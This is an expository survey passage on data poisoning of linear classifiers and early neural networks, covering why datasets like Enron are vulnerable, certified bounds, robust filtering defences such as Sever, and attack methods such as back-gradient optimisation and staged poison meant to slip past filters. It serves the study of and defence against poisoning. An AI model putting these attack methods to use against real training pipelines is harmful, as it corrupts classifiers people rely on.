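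Adult consists of census records labelled by income. Filtered Enron is Enron without the 3 percent of points nearest to the clean SVM's boundary. Logistic regression gave similar results, with increases ranging from 1.8 points on MNIST-1-7 to about 33 on both versions of Enron.

### Separation, spread and room

Suya and colleagues take the weight vector θ of the classifier trained on clean data and measure three quantities along it:

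- Separation is the difference between the average scores θ·x of the two classes.
- Spread is the standard deviation of the scores within a class. The two classes' variances are averaged, weighted by class size.
- Room is the difference between the highest and lowest scores that any feasible point can have.

Doubling θ doubles all three without changing any prediction, so only their ratios are comparable between datasets.

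In the earlier example with one useful feature, the class averages are 1 and −1, so the separation is 2. If the attacker can use any value from −r to r, the room is 2r and the ratio of separation to room is 1/r. The attack reversed the classifier once r exceeded 33.3, which is when this ratio falls below ε = 0.03. While every point has a positive loss, the average clean point pulls on the weight with a strength of half the separation, and a poisoned point can pull with a strength of half the room. The poison can therefore outweigh the clean data if ε times the room is greater than the separation.

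Every dataset in the table has a ratio above 0.03 except Enron, at 0.01, and filtered Enron. But this rule is only a rough guide for real data, where the SVM can use many other features. The attacks on Enron raised the error to 35 percent, far short of a complete reversal.

### The best attack on a single feature

Suya and colleagues worked out the best attack exactly for a simple case. The data have one feature x, and the two classes are equally common and normally distributed with the same standard deviation. The classifier predicts the sign of wx + b, where w is either 1 or −1 and b sets the threshold between the classes. The attacker can place poisoned points anywhere from −u to u, and this interval must extend at least 1 beyond the midpoint between the class averages on both sides.

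The attacker needs at most two kinds of poisoned point: points at −u labelled positive and points at u labelled negative. If u is large enough, these points have such a high loss under the correct classifier that the reversed classifier has a lower total loss. The SVM then learns w = −1, and its test error can reach 100 percent minus the clean error. Reversal does the most damage when the classes are well separated, but it then requires a larger u.

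If u is too small for a reversal, the attacker can only shift the threshold, and does so by placing all the poison at one end. Since w is fixed, every point with a positive loss pulls equally hard on the threshold, however far away it is. The threshold moves until enough additional clean points have a positive loss to balance the poison.

Suppose the class averages are −5 and 5, the standard deviation is 5/3 and ε is 3 percent. The clean error is 0.13 percent. If u is below about 199, the attacker can move the threshold by 1.4, which raises the error to 0.8 percent. If u is larger, the attacker can reverse the classifier, which raises the error to 99.87 percent.

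Tripling the standard deviation to 5 raises the clean error to 15.9 percent, but shifting the threshold then raises the error only to 16.0 percent. When the classes overlap this much, moving the threshold corrects almost as many mistakes as it causes. More spread therefore leads to a higher error after poisoning, but not necessarily to a larger increase from poisoning, which is what the table measures.

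The theorem also allows no intermediate increases in error. In this example, a shift adds at most ε to the error, because each poisoned point can offset the pull of only one clean point, while a reversal makes the classifier wrong most of the time. Neither matches the 8-point increase on Dogfish or the 32-point increase on Enron.

This is largely because the size of w is fixed. When Suya and colleagues trained ordinary SVMs on such data and put all the poison at u, increasing u made the learned weight smaller, because a small weight reduces the loss on extreme points. The threshold lies at −b/w, so the same change in b moves it further when w is smaller. Once u was large enough, the error rose gradually with u, and it rose more for classes with more spread. This is closer to what happens on real data, but there is no proof that this attack is the best one when w can vary.

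### A bound for any dataset

For data of any shape, Suya and colleagues prove that the test error after the best attack is at most

average hinge loss of the clean classifier on clean data + ε × (1 + room).

This is a looser version of the minimax bound of Steinhardt and colleagues, with θ set to the clean classifier's weights. It assumes that the clean decision boundary passes through the feasible range, so no feasible point has a loss above 1 + room. The first term is small if the classes are far apart and have little spread, because few clean points then score below 1 on their own side. The second term limits how much loss the attacker can add.

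In the example with one useful feature and r = 2, the clean loss is 0 and the room is 4, so the bound is 0.03 × 5, or 15 percent. The minimax bound was 9 percent, and the true error was 0.

A low bound shows that a dataset is hard to poison, but a dataset with a high bound may be hard to poison too. Suya and colleagues searched for the weights that gave the lowest bound and got about 20 percent for MNIST-1-7 and 35 percent for Dogfish, while the best attacks reached only 3.6 and 8.7 percent. MNIST-1-7 is therefore robust to known attacks, but nobody has ruled out a much stronger one. Suya and colleagues think the true worst case is probably well below the bound, because the hinge loss overstates the number of mistakes.

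The known attacks are not optimal, since several did less damage on Enron when they used more poison. An optimal attacker could always choose additional points that have no effect, so more poison would never reduce the damage.

### How well the explanation fits

Clean error is a poor guide to vulnerability. Poisoning raises the error on Adult by only 3.2 points, from 21.5 percent, but raises the error on filtered Enron by 33.1 points, from 0.2 percent. Removing the points near Enron's decision boundary eliminated almost all the clean errors but didn't make the dataset any harder to poison.

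Adult fits the explanation less well than the table suggests. The table's ratios leave out test points that the clean classifier gets wrong, because poisoning raises the error only through new mistakes. For most of the datasets, this makes little difference. For Adult, including those points reduces the ratio of separation to spread from 9.65 to 1.45, close to Enron's 1.15 on the same basis. The ratio of separation to room is still 0.18, against 0.01 for Enron. Adult's error may increase only slightly because its classes overlap, so shifting the boundary corrects many mistakes as well as causing new ones, and because there is too little room for a reversal.

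Enron's scores also do not resemble the normal distributions in the theorem. If two equally common normal classes had a separation of 1.18 times their spread, even the best classifier would misclassify about 28 percent of examples, but the SVM's clean error on Enron is 2.9 percent.

The Dogfish result depends on which images one uses to measure the damage. The attacker knew the small set of test images, and at ε = 3 percent the best attack raised the error on them to 31.8 percent, but the highest error on the clean training images was only 6.5 percent. Suya and colleagues concluded that the attacks had overfitted to the test images, and they used both sets to estimate the increase of 7.9 points. Using the test images alone would have made Dogfish look almost as vulnerable as Enron.

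Of the table's only seven rows, three use the same collection of digits and two use the same emails. A correlation across so few datasets could have other causes. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) adds Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, but its indiscriminate attack only flips labels.

Experiments that changed one dataset are better evidence. Suya and colleagues let the attacker use larger pixel values on MNIST-1-7, which increases the room without changing the clean data. When the limit rose from 1 to 5, the ratio of separation to room fell from 0.23 to 0.05, and the attack increased error by 7.8 percentage points instead of 2.4. Dogfish has the same ratio and almost the same increase in error. With a limit of 10, the increase was 15.6 percentage points. These poisoned points are not valid images, but the test shows that room affects the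 damage.

The effect of spread is harder to isolate. Suya and colleagues replaced MNIST images far from the boundary with copies of images close to it, in both the training and test sets. With the most copies, the ratio of separation to spread fell from 6.25 to 4.55, and the increase in error from poisoning grew to 8.1 points, although the clean error stayed near 1 percent. The ratio of separation to room also fell, to 0.12. But in the pixel experiment, the same ratio led to an increase of only 3.6 points, so the change in room probably explains only part of the effect.

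### Less room and better features

A filter can reduce the attacker's room to place poisoned points without changing how well the classes separate. Suya and colleagues protected Enron with both the L2 and slab filters, which raised the ratio of separation to room from 0.01 to 0.11. At ε = 3 percent, the attacks raised test error to 28.8 percent with the filters and 34.8 percent without them. On MNIST-1-7 with ε = 10 percent, the same kind of defence cut the increase in test error from 7.7 percentage points to 1.0.

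With the filters, Enron had a higher ratio of separation to room than Dogfish has without a filter, but Enron's error still rose by 25.6 points, more than three times the increase on Dogfish. The filters may have helped so little because they left Enron's ratio of separation to spread at 1.18.

Better features could improve both ratios. To test this, Suya and colleagues trained linear classifiers to distinguish trucks from ships in CIFAR-10. They took features from LeNet, a small neural network, and from ResNet-18, a deeper one, at several stages of its training. The attacker could choose any feature values within the range of the clean data. As the features improved, both ratios rose and the attacks did less damage. The correlation between each ratio and the increase in error was −0.98, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship.

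The training data for the networks in this experiment included trucks and ships. When Suya and colleagues removed those classes, the correlations weakened to −0.66 for separation relative to spread and −0.90 for separation relative to room. ResNet-18 features from later in training still gave more protection than earlier ones.

Good features do not help much if the attacker can submit arbitrary inputs. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) attacked a linear classifier trained on the outputs of a fixed, trusted network. With ε = 3 percent and no limits on the poisoned images, accuracy fell by 29.5 points when the network was trained on the same dataset as the classifier, and by 39.4 points when it was trained on a different one.

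The poisoned images had extreme pixel values and no recognisable content, so a filter could easily have removed them. When Lu and colleagues required the poisoned images to resemble clean ones, the same attack reduced accuracy by only 2.5 and 4.4 points. They later developed an attack that first chooses harmful feature values, then searches for realistic images that produce them. This attack did more damage than the original under the same restriction.

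### Learning one example at a time

In online learning, where the learner adjusts its weights after each new example, how easy a dataset is to poison also depends on the difficulty of the task. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, compare two artificial tasks with ε = 10 percent and a filter that rejects points longer than 1.

In the easy task, the only feature is 1 or −1 and equals the label. The attacker cannot cause mistakes on more than 10 percent of the clean examples. In the hard task, there are 10,000 features, and each clean example has exactly one non-zero feature, which equals its label. The attacker can almost certainly cause mistakes on at least half of the first million clean examples.

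The hard task is vulnerable because each clean example informs only one weight. Each feature appears about once in 10,000 clean examples, so the learner can increase its weight by at most 1. A poisoned point with a positive label and a value of −0.01 in every feature has length 1 and can reduce all 10,000 weights by up to 0.01 each. The 1,000 poisoned points added over the same period can therefore reduce every weight by up to 10. Along the direction that weights all features equally, the separation is 0.02 and the room is 2. The ratio is 0.01, as on Enron, compared with 1 in the easy task.

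Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern on real data with 10% of the examples poisoned. The error over the whole stream was lowest on a breast cancer dataset with nine features and highest on IMDB, where attacks on weakly defended learners could cause more mistakes than there were poisoned points. MNIST-1-7 was in between, even though it had 784 features and their version of IMDB had 100, so the number of features alone does not determine the difficulty. These error rates include mistakes made before the learner had seen much data, which also makes a hard task look more vulnerable.

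In 2022, Wenxiao Wang, Levine and Feizi proposed the Lethal Dose Conjecture, which concerns attacks on a single test point. They conjectured that if the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to classify that point correctly, a training set of N examples can tolerate on the order of N/n poisoned ones. Suya and colleagues argue that adding up these results across test points overstates the danger of indiscriminate attacks, because the attacker has to use the same poison against every point. The conjecture also doesn't account for how much room the attacker has. In the pixel experiment by Suya and colleagues, the damage grew more than sixfold while the clean data and n stayed the same.

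Even within one dataset, some test points are easier to attack than others. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) considers the hypothesis that points that are easy to classify are hard to poison. Gupta and colleagues calculate upper and lower bounds on the number of label changes needed to attack a given test point.

### When an ordinary SVM provably resists

*On the Error Resistance of Hinge Loss Minimization* (Talwar, 2020) proves that an SVM with a limit on the size of its weights can withstand poisoning if the clean data meet two conditions. First, no point is longer than 1, and some boundary separates the classes with every point at least a distance γ from it. Second, the data form "dense pancakes", meaning that for any weight vector θ, nearly every clean point x with label y has almost the same value of y θ·x as at least a fraction ρ of the clean data.

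The proof uses the balance of pulls:

1. Suppose the SVM misclassifies a clean point that lies in a dense pancake. The other clean points in the pancake have almost the same low score, so they all have a positive loss.
2. Each of them pulls the weights towards the correct boundary with a strength of at least γ. For n clean points, the combined pull is at least ργn.
3. The poisoned points have to balance this pull. Their combined pull is at most εn, because no point is longer than 1.
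4. If ε is below ργ/2, the poison is too weak, so the SVM cannot have misclassified the point.

For example, with ρ = 0.5 and γ = 0.1, the SVM tolerates any ε below 2.5 percent. Its error is then at most the small share of clean points outside dense pancakes, which can be far less than ε. A learner can therefore do better on suitable data than Kearns and Li's worst-case limit.

An attacker who only flips labels is much weaker under these conditions, because the flipped examples point in many different directions and their effects largely cancel. Talwar shows that for certain bell-shaped distributions with d features, the SVM can tolerate a constant fraction of flipped labels if γ is at least a constant times 1/√d.

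For arbitrary poisoned points, however, the tolerated fraction still shrinks in proportion to γ. *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (2024) removes this dependence by giving training points different weights in the hinge loss, but it still assumes a dense-pancake condition. *Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (2025) adapts the condition to classifiers that use only a few features.

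## Which algorithms come with a proof that they withstand poisoning?

Several learning algorithms have proven error bounds that do not worsen as the number of features grows, as long as the clean data do not vary too much in any one direction. Most of them build on a method for estimating an average from partly poisoned data. Averages matter because poisoned points change an SVM only through their combined pull on the weights.

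### Estimating an average

Suppose the clean data have d independent standard normal features and the defender wants to estimate their average. A distance filter has to accept points about √d from the centre, so the attacker can place all the poison that far out in the same direction, which moves the average by about ε√d. With ε = 3 percent and Enron's 5,116 features, the shift is 0.03 × 71.5 ≈ 2.1, about twice the standard deviation of a single feature. This example uses only the number of features from Enron, because real word counts are not normally distributed.

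Medians have the same problem. For a single feature, three extreme poisoned points per 100 clean ones move the median only to about the 51.5th percentile of the clean data, a shift of 0.04. But the same poisoned points can be extreme in every feature at once, and 5,116 shifts of 0.04 add up to a distance of about 2.7. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the data, can also have an error of order ε√d (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019, *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*). The Tukey median avoids this growth because it is chosen to be close to the median along every direction at once. Its error for normal data is of order ε in any number of dimensions, but computing it is NP-hard in general.

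### A shifted average increases the variance

In 2016, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (*Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*) and Lai, Rao and Vempala (*Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance*) independently found efficient ways around this problem. Both groups used the fact that a few points can move an average a long way only if they lie far out in the same direction, which increases the variance in that direction.

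To calculate the increase, let D be the distance between the averages of the clean and poisoned points, and let η = ε/(1 + ε) be the poisoned share of the whole dataset.

1. The poison moves the overall average by δ = ηD.
2. Along the line between the two averages, the variance of the mixed data is the weighted average of the two groups' variances, plus η(1 − η)D² for the gap between them.
3. Replacing D with δ/η turns the extra term into δ²(1 − η)/η, which equals δ²/ε.

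In the example with 5,116 features, a shift of 2.1 adds more than 140 to a variance that would otherwise be about 1. If the defender ensures that the poison adds no more than 1 to the variance in any direction, δ²/ε is at most 1, so the shift δ is at most √ε. For ε = 3 percent, this limit is 0.17, regardless of the number of features.

This leads to a simple filtering algorithm:

1. Remove points that are extremely far from most of the others.
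2. Compute the average of the remaining points and the direction in which they vary most.
3. If the variance in that direction is no larger than clean data could plausibly have, return the average.
4. Otherwise, score each point by its squared distance from the average along that direction, remove points with high scores, and go back to step 2.

*Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) developed a version that is fast enough for real datasets, because each round needs little more than the direction of largest variance. The defender can draw a random cut-off between zero and the highest score and remove every point at or above it, so that each point's chance of removal is proportional to its score. Whenever the variance is too high, the poisoned points account for at least half of the total score, so on average each round removes at least as many poisoned points as clean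 ones. In the example, the first round would remove all 124 poisoned points and about five of the 4,137 clean ones.

The simple SVD filter keeps points that lie along the directions of highest variance, whereas the variance-based filter treats points far out along such a direction as suspect.

An attacker can still try to mislead the filtering algorithm. Lai and colleagues describe a decoy that splits a tenth of the poison equally between the two ends of a line through the centre. These points make the variance largest along that line but do not move the average. The rest of the poison lies closer to the centre, at right angles to the line, and does move the average. The algorithm can remove the decoy in one round and find the harmful points in a later one.

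Lai and colleagues instead remove distant points, rank all directions by variance, and split them into a top and a bottom half. The remaining poison can add only a limited amount of variance in total, so it cannot add much to all the directions in the top half at once. The bottom half therefore has little extra variance, and the ordinary average is accurate there. The algorithm then repeats this within the top half until one dimension is left, where it takes the median. For 5,116 features, this takes about 12 halvings. The errors from different halvings are at right angles to one another, so for normal data with equal spread in every direction the total error is of order ε√log(d), which grows very slowly with the number of features d. Their program took a couple of seconds on a laptop for 5,000 points with 500 features.

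### How accurate can the estimate be?

If the defender knows only that the clean variance is at most 1 in every direction, no method can guarantee an error of smaller order than √ε. Suppose 3 percent of the data lie 5.8 units from the rest in one direction. They add about 1 to the variance and 0.17 to the average. The defender cannot tell whether they are poison or a small but genuine part of the distribution.

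Stronger assumptions about the clean data give better estimates. If the clean data are normal with a variance of exactly 1 in every direction, the defender can treat a variance only slightly above 1 as a sign of poisoning. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that a threshold of 1 plus a term of order ε log(1/ε) works. The extra variance δ²/ε is then at most of order ε log(1/ε), so δ is at most of order ε√log(1/ε). Ignoring constants, this bound is about 0.06 for ε = 3 percent. No method can achieve an error of smaller order than ε, even with unlimited data and computing power.

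These figures leave out sampling error. With d standard normal features, the average of n clean points typically misses the true average by √(d/n). For a dataset the size of Enron, with 5,116 features and 4,137 points, that is 1.1, far more than the 0.17 that the attacker could add. Reducing the sampling error to 0.17 would take about 170,000 points.

The defender may not know ε, the fraction of the data that is poisoned. Diakonikolas and colleagues suggest running the algorithm for a range of values, such as 1, 2 and 4 percent, and comparing the estimates on a separate part of the data. That part may also contain poisoned points, but a comparison that allows for a few percent of them can still reject estimates that are far off.

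### From averages to a boundary

A good estimate of an average gives a good classifier in the special case where the features are standard normal and the label is the sign of θ*·x, for a vector θ* of length 1. The average of y x over the clean data is then about 0.8 θ*, which is perpendicular to the correct boundary. A bias of 2.1 is larger than 0.8, so an attacker who gets past a distance filter could reverse the estimated classifier. A bias of 0.17 can turn the boundary by at most about 12 degrees. Since the features are equally spread in all directions, the classifier then misclassifies at most about 7 percent (12/180) of new examples.

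For other distributions, the average of y x may not point across the best boundary. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) extends the approach to any learner that minimises an average loss by applying the variance test to gradients instead of feature vectors. A point's gradient describes how its loss changes as each weight changes. For the hinge loss, the gradient is the opposite of the point's pull on the weights, so points with zero loss have a gradient of zero.

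Sever works as follows:

1. Train the classifier in the ordinary way on all remaining points.
2. Compute every point's gradient at the learned weights, and subtract the average gradient.
3. Find the direction in which these gradients vary most, which is the top singular direction of the gradient matrix.
4. Score each point by the squared length of its gradient along that direction, and remove points with high scores.
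5. Retrain and repeat until the variance is low enough.

In the earlier example with one useful feature, take λ = 10 and 3 poisoned points at −40 for every 100 clean ones. The first SVM learns a weight of −0.019 and misclassifies every clean point. In the useful feature, the clean gradients are all −1 and the poisoned ones are 40. Together they have a variance of about 47, compared with about 1 in each noise feature. Sever removes the poisoned points, and the retrained SVM has a weight of 0.1 and classifies every clean point correctly. The loss filter fails on data like these, as shown earlier.

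The hinge loss can cause trouble because its gradient is undefined where a point scores exactly 1. Without regularisation, the weight in this example is −0.025 and the poisoned points have exactly that score. Diakonikolas and colleagues set the gradient to zero in that case, which would hide the poison. A defender could instead use each point's actual contribution to the stationarity condition, a y x. For the poisoned points, this has length 33.3, so they stand out again.

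### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem for Sever allows the adversary to replace a share η of the training set, which is a stronger attack than adding points. It assumes that, for any permitted weights, the gradients of the remaining clean points have variance at most σ² in every direction, and that their average is within σ√η of the average over the whole distribution. Then, with probability at least 90 percent, Sever returns weights at which the true average loss has a slope of at most order σ√η in any direction, plus the learner's own error. The number of features does not appear in this bound.

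The proof has two cases after each round of training. If the gradients vary too much in some direction, the filter removes at least as much poison as clean data on average. Otherwise, by the variance argument, the average gradient of the mixed data is close to that of the clean data. Training has made the mixed average almost zero, so the clean average must be small too.

A convex loss with a small slope is close to its minimum. If the weights have length at most r and the features have an average squared value of at most 1 along any direction, the SVM's true hinge loss exceeds that of the best such classifier by at most order (1 + r)√η. Diakonikolas and colleagues also bound the excess loss without a fixed limit on the best classifier's weights. This bound is of order η^(1/4) and assumes that few points lie close to any flat surface.

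Neither version of the theorem gives a useful error bound for a dataset like Enron. At ε = 3 percent, η^(1/4) is 0.41 before multiplying by an unspecified constant, and an excess hinge loss of 0.41 could mean 41 more mistakes per 100 messages. The theorem also needs on the order of d log(d/η)/η examples, which is about two million for 5,116 features if the constant is 1. The theorem explains why Sever's error need not grow with dimension, but the evidence that Sever protects a spam filter comes from experiments.

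A related algorithm uses robust averages at every small step of training. It needs weaker conditions, because the clean points that satisfy them may change as the weights change. But it must run the filter on the entire dataset at each step, whereas Sever usually retrains only a few times.

### Sever on poisoned spam data

Diakonikolas and colleagues tested Sever on the Enron data, with 1,035 test emails. They created the poison with an attack algorithm from Koh and colleagues, using 96 settings. They compared Sever with an undefended SVM, with filters based on distance, loss and gradient size, and with RANSAC, which trains on many random subsets and keeps the best result.

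| ε | Defence | Highest test error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 3% |
| 1% | Sever, two rounds | 7.34% |
| 1% | Other methods | 13.43% to 20.48% |
| 3% | Sever, two rounds | 13.53% |
| 3% | Sever, three rounds on the six worst attacks | at most 7.4% |

At ε = 1 percent, the best attack still raised Sever's error 4.3 points above the clean error, which is more than four mistakes per poisoned point. At ε = 3 percent, Sever kept the error at or below 7 percent for 42 of the 48 attacks that Diakonikolas and colleagues examined, but the other six did much more damage. In those six, the first SVM classified some of the poisoned points correctly, so their gradients were zero and Sever could not detect them. After Sever removed the other poisoned points, the new SVM misclassified the ones that remained, which gave them nonzero gradients, and a third round removed most of them.

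With three rounds, the result is close to the roughly 6 percent expected of a learner with the fewest training mistakes. But Diakonikolas and colleagues added the third round after seeing which attacks had succeeded. They also chose the regularisation strength using the clean data and set the number of points to remove using the true ε, neither of which a real defender would have. When ε was 3 percent, they removed about 10 percent of each class over all rounds, enough to discard every poisoned message even if the attacker had labelled them all as spam.

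On artificial data with 500 normally distributed features, the error without poisoning was 5.8 percent. Sever's error never exceeded 9.05 percent against 56 attacks at each of several poisoning levels up to ε = 3 percent. Some of the attacks raised the loss filter's error above 30 percent at ε = 1.5 percent.

In both experiments, the worst attack on Sever was the most damaging of a fixed collection, and the attacker did not adjust each poisoned point to get past Sever. In a separate regression experiment on drug data, Diakonikolas and colleagues did tune two attack parameters against Sever, and its error stayed fairly low. It is unclear whether anyone has since designed a full attack on Sever's SVM. An attacker could prepare several groups of poisoned points that become visible one after another, so that some remain when Sever stops after a fixed number of rounds. This would not work against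 the version in the theorem if the theorem's assumptions held, because that version does not stop after a fixed number of rounds.

### Linear classifiers under malicious noise

Learning theorists have studied poisoned linear classifiers for much longer. They usually ask how large a poisoned share η an efficient learner can tolerate and still reach a target error e. Kearns and Li showed that η cannot exceed about e in the worst case. Their efficient algorithm tolerates only about e/d, where d is the number of features, according to *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate*. For a target error of 10 percent and Enron's 5,116 features, that is one poisoned message in about 51,000.

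To do better, later algorithms assume that the clean features have a convenient distribution, often one that is isotropic and log-concave. Isotropic means that the features have mean 0, variance 1 and no correlation with each other. Log-concave means that the logarithm of the probability density is concave, so the density has a single peak and falls off at least exponentially. The normal distribution and the uniform distribution over a cube are both log-concave.

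Klivans, Long and Servedio gave the first efficient algorithms for this case in *Learning Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* (2009). Awasthi, Balcan and Long raised the tolerated noise rate to near the theoretical limit in *The Power of Localization for Efficiently Learning Linear Separators with Noise* (2013). In *Learning Geometric Concepts with Nasty Noise* (2017), Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart gave an algorithm that tolerates nasty noise at a rate of the optimal order when the features are normally distributed. Later work extended this to all isotropic log-concave distributions.

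The newest algorithms assume a wide margin as well as concentrated data. They can tolerate a fixed fraction of poisoned training data, no matter how small the target error is.

| Work | Noise | Assumption about clean data | Poisoned share tolerated for target error e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns and Li | Malicious | None | Order e/d |
| Klivans, Long and Servedio | Malicious | Isotropic, log-concave | Below the optimal order |
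| *The Power of Localization for Efficiently Learning Linear Separators with Noise* | Malicious | Isotropic, log-concave | Close to order e |
| *Learning Geometric Concepts with Nasty Noise* | Nasty | Normal | Order e |
| *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* | Malicious | Wide margin, concentrated data | A constant |
| *Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* | Malicious | As above, with few relevant features | A constant |

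The constant rates are consistent with Kearns and Li's result, because their worst case relies on a small group of clean examples that no other clean data help classify. A wide margin and dense pancakes make such groups rare.

### Do word counts meet these assumptions?

Word counts are not log-concave. They are whole numbers, and most are zero. Suppose a word appears once in 1 percent of messages and never in the rest. The count's standard deviation is about 0.1, so every message that contains the word lies about ten standard deviations from the average. A normally distributed feature would practically never take a value that extreme. An algorithm that assumes normally distributed features could therefore flag a genuine message with a few rare words as poison.

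The other assumptions also fit poorly. One condition requires that few points lie close to any flat surface, but all the messages that lack a given word lie on one, so the condition fails for every rare word. Rare words also make it easy to find weights that give many messages unusual scores, which conflicts with the dense-pancake condition that the constant noise rates depend on.

Sever's version with limited weights needs only a bound on variance, which is easier to meet. Word counts always have one, but it may be large because long emails contain many more words of every kind. If the clean gradients have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction, an attacker who controls 3% of the data can shift the average by about 10 × √0.03, or 1.7, while less than doubling the variance. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that real data often vary a lot in a few directions and little in the others,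 and that Sever cannot yet take advantage of this.

If each feature records only whether a word occurs, its value is 0 or 1. Diakonikolas and colleagues (2016) showed how to estimate the distribution of such features with an error of order √(ε log(1/ε)) if the features are independent. But words are not independent, because messages about meetings also tend to mention rooms and times. Their proof also needs the number of examples to grow with the sixth power of the number of features, although they did not try to reduce this.

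An algorithm can work even when its assumptions are not met, and Sever worked on Enron without a meaningful guarantee. The defender can also check part of the variance argument directly. If the data left after filtering have a variance of at most V in every direction and at most ε poisoned points per clean one, their average is within √(εV) of the average of the remaining clean points, whatever their distribution. The defender can measure V, but still has to assume that the filter has not removed an important group of clean points.

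### Marking the predictions that are safe

A learner that cannot guarantee a low error on all inputs may still guarantee that some of its predictions are correct. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) defines a prediction as robustly reliable if it is certain to be correct as long as the attacker stays within a stated budget. This guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the test example in advance and designs the poison to cause a mistake on it. By contrast, the SVM certificates described earlier show only that poison could not have changed a prediction, which could still be wrong.

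Such a guarantee can come from counting mistakes. Suppose some linear classifier labels every clean example correctly, and the attacker has added at most b poisoned points. That classifier then makes at most b mistakes on the whole training set. So if every linear classifier with at most b training mistakes gives a new example the same label, that label must be correct.

For example, suppose the training data has 100 messages, scored 1 to 100 with one message at each score, and those above 50 are labeled "spam". If at most 3 of the messages are poisoned, the true cut-off could be anywhere from 47 to just under 54, because each of these cut-offs disagrees with at most 3 labels. The learner can therefore guarantee that a new message with a score of 80 is spam, but it can't guarantee a label for one with a score of 52.

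Checking every classifier that makes few mistakes is hard in high dimensions, for the same reasons that finding the best one is. Balcan and colleagues give polynomial-time algorithms for linear classifiers when the clean data follow a log-concave distribution. The guarantee, at least in this simple form, also assumes that a perfect linear classifier exists.

On Enron, the rule would guarantee almost nothing without further restrictions, because two linear classifiers can usually fit all the training labels and still disagree on a new email. Restricting the weights or requiring a margin could reduce the disagreement, but the defender would then have to assume that the true classifier meets the same restriction.

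### When most of the data are poisoned

All the guarantees so far require most of the data to be clean. If only a quarter is clean (ε = 300 percent), the attacker can invent three other datasets that look just as natural as the real one. Newsletters might be spam in one and legitimate in another. The defender then has no way to tell which of the four datasets is real.

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016), by Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, considers two approaches. In one, called list-decodable learning, the learner returns a short list of candidates instead of one answer, and succeeds if at least one candidate is good. If a fraction α of the data is real, the attacker can create about 1/α convincing alternatives, so the list needs at least about 1/α candidates.

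In the semi-verified model, the defender also has a few trusted examples drawn from the real distribution. The defender first computes the list of candidate classifiers from the untrusted data, then tests each one on the trusted examples. With 20 trusted messages, a classifier with an error of 5 percent makes one mistake on average, while one that is no better than guessing makes about ten. The number of trusted examples needed to choose a candidate grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, so it can be much smaller than the number of features. Training a classifier on trusted data alone would usually take far more examples.

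This partly answers the question that Koh and colleagues left open, whether a small trusted set could help against poisoning. But the trusted examples have to be independent of the candidates, because an attacker who knew those 20 messages in advance could try to create a false explanation that fits all of them.

According to Diakonikolas and colleagues, the algorithm in *Learning from Untrusted Data* requires solving a large semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem that becomes slow to solve on big datasets. They also say it is noticeably less accurate than ordinary training, even on unpoisoned data.

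The candidates may also be inaccurate. With ε = 300 percent, the variance argument allows a bias of up to √3, or 1.7 standard deviations, before the poison adds 3 × 1/3 = 1 to the variance. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that earlier list-decodable algorithms could produce only low-accuracy lists, and that learners using trusted examples inherited the lists' errors. It investigates whether more accurate lists are possible. The best way to combine a few trusted examples with a lot of untrusted data is still an open problem.

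## Do neural networks behave the same way?

Published attacks have usually done less damage to neural networks than to SVMs. With ε = 3 percent, an attack from 2022 raised the test error of four networks by 1 to 6 percentage points on two image datasets, while the best attacks on an undefended SVM raise it by about 32 on Enron. However, nobody has proved that networks are safe at this level. The published guarantees for networks against arbitrary poisoned points hold only when less than 1 percent of the training data is poisoned, and the limit is far lower on harder datasets.

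### A loss with more than one low point

A neural network passes the features through several layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple function to each sum, such as replacing negative values with zero. The last layer is a linear classifier, but it works on features the earlier layers have learned. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps, each based on a small batch of examples.

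The loss is no longer convex, even for a network with only two weights. Suppose the score is u × v × x, and the only training point has x = 1 and label +1. The hinge loss is zero at u = v = 1 and at u = v = −1, but it is 1 halfway between them, at u = v = 0. A convex function cannot rise between two minima. Which minimum training reaches depends on the random start. Both minima give the same predictions here, but in a larger network different minima may give different predictions.

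With an SVM, an attacker can choose bad weights, add points that make the gradient zero there, and be certain that training will end at those weights. The attacker loses this guarantee with a network, because a zero gradient only ensures that training would stay at the bad weights if it reached them. At u = v = 0, for example, the loss is not at its lowest, but both gradients are zero because each is proportional to the other weight. An attacker who does not know the random initial weights and the order of the batches can only simulate training and hope that the defender's run turns out similarly.

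The upper bound of Steinhardt and colleagues fails too, because it assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss on the mixed data. A large network often gets close to zero training loss, but it can do this by fitting every label, right or wrong, so a low training loss is little evidence of a low test error. The proof that an attacker needs only two distinct points also fails, because it replaces several poisoned points with their average. This works only if the average affects the weights in the same way as the original points do together.

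### Predicting how a network will train

Biggio and colleagues moved a poisoned point step by step, using the stationarity condition to predict how the trained SVM would respond. For a model with p weights, this prediction involves a table of p² numbers, which is a trillion for a network with a million weights. The method also requires training to converge very close to a minimum.

Muñoz-González, Biggio and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, avoided both problems by treating training as a fixed number of steps:

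1. The attacker trains a copy of the defender's model for, say, 200 steps.
2. The attacker calculates how the loss on a validation set would change if the final weights changed slightly.
3. The attacker then goes back through the training steps in reverse order and works out how a small movement of the poisoned point would have altered each one.
4. The attacker moves the point in the direction that most increases the validation loss, and repeats the process.

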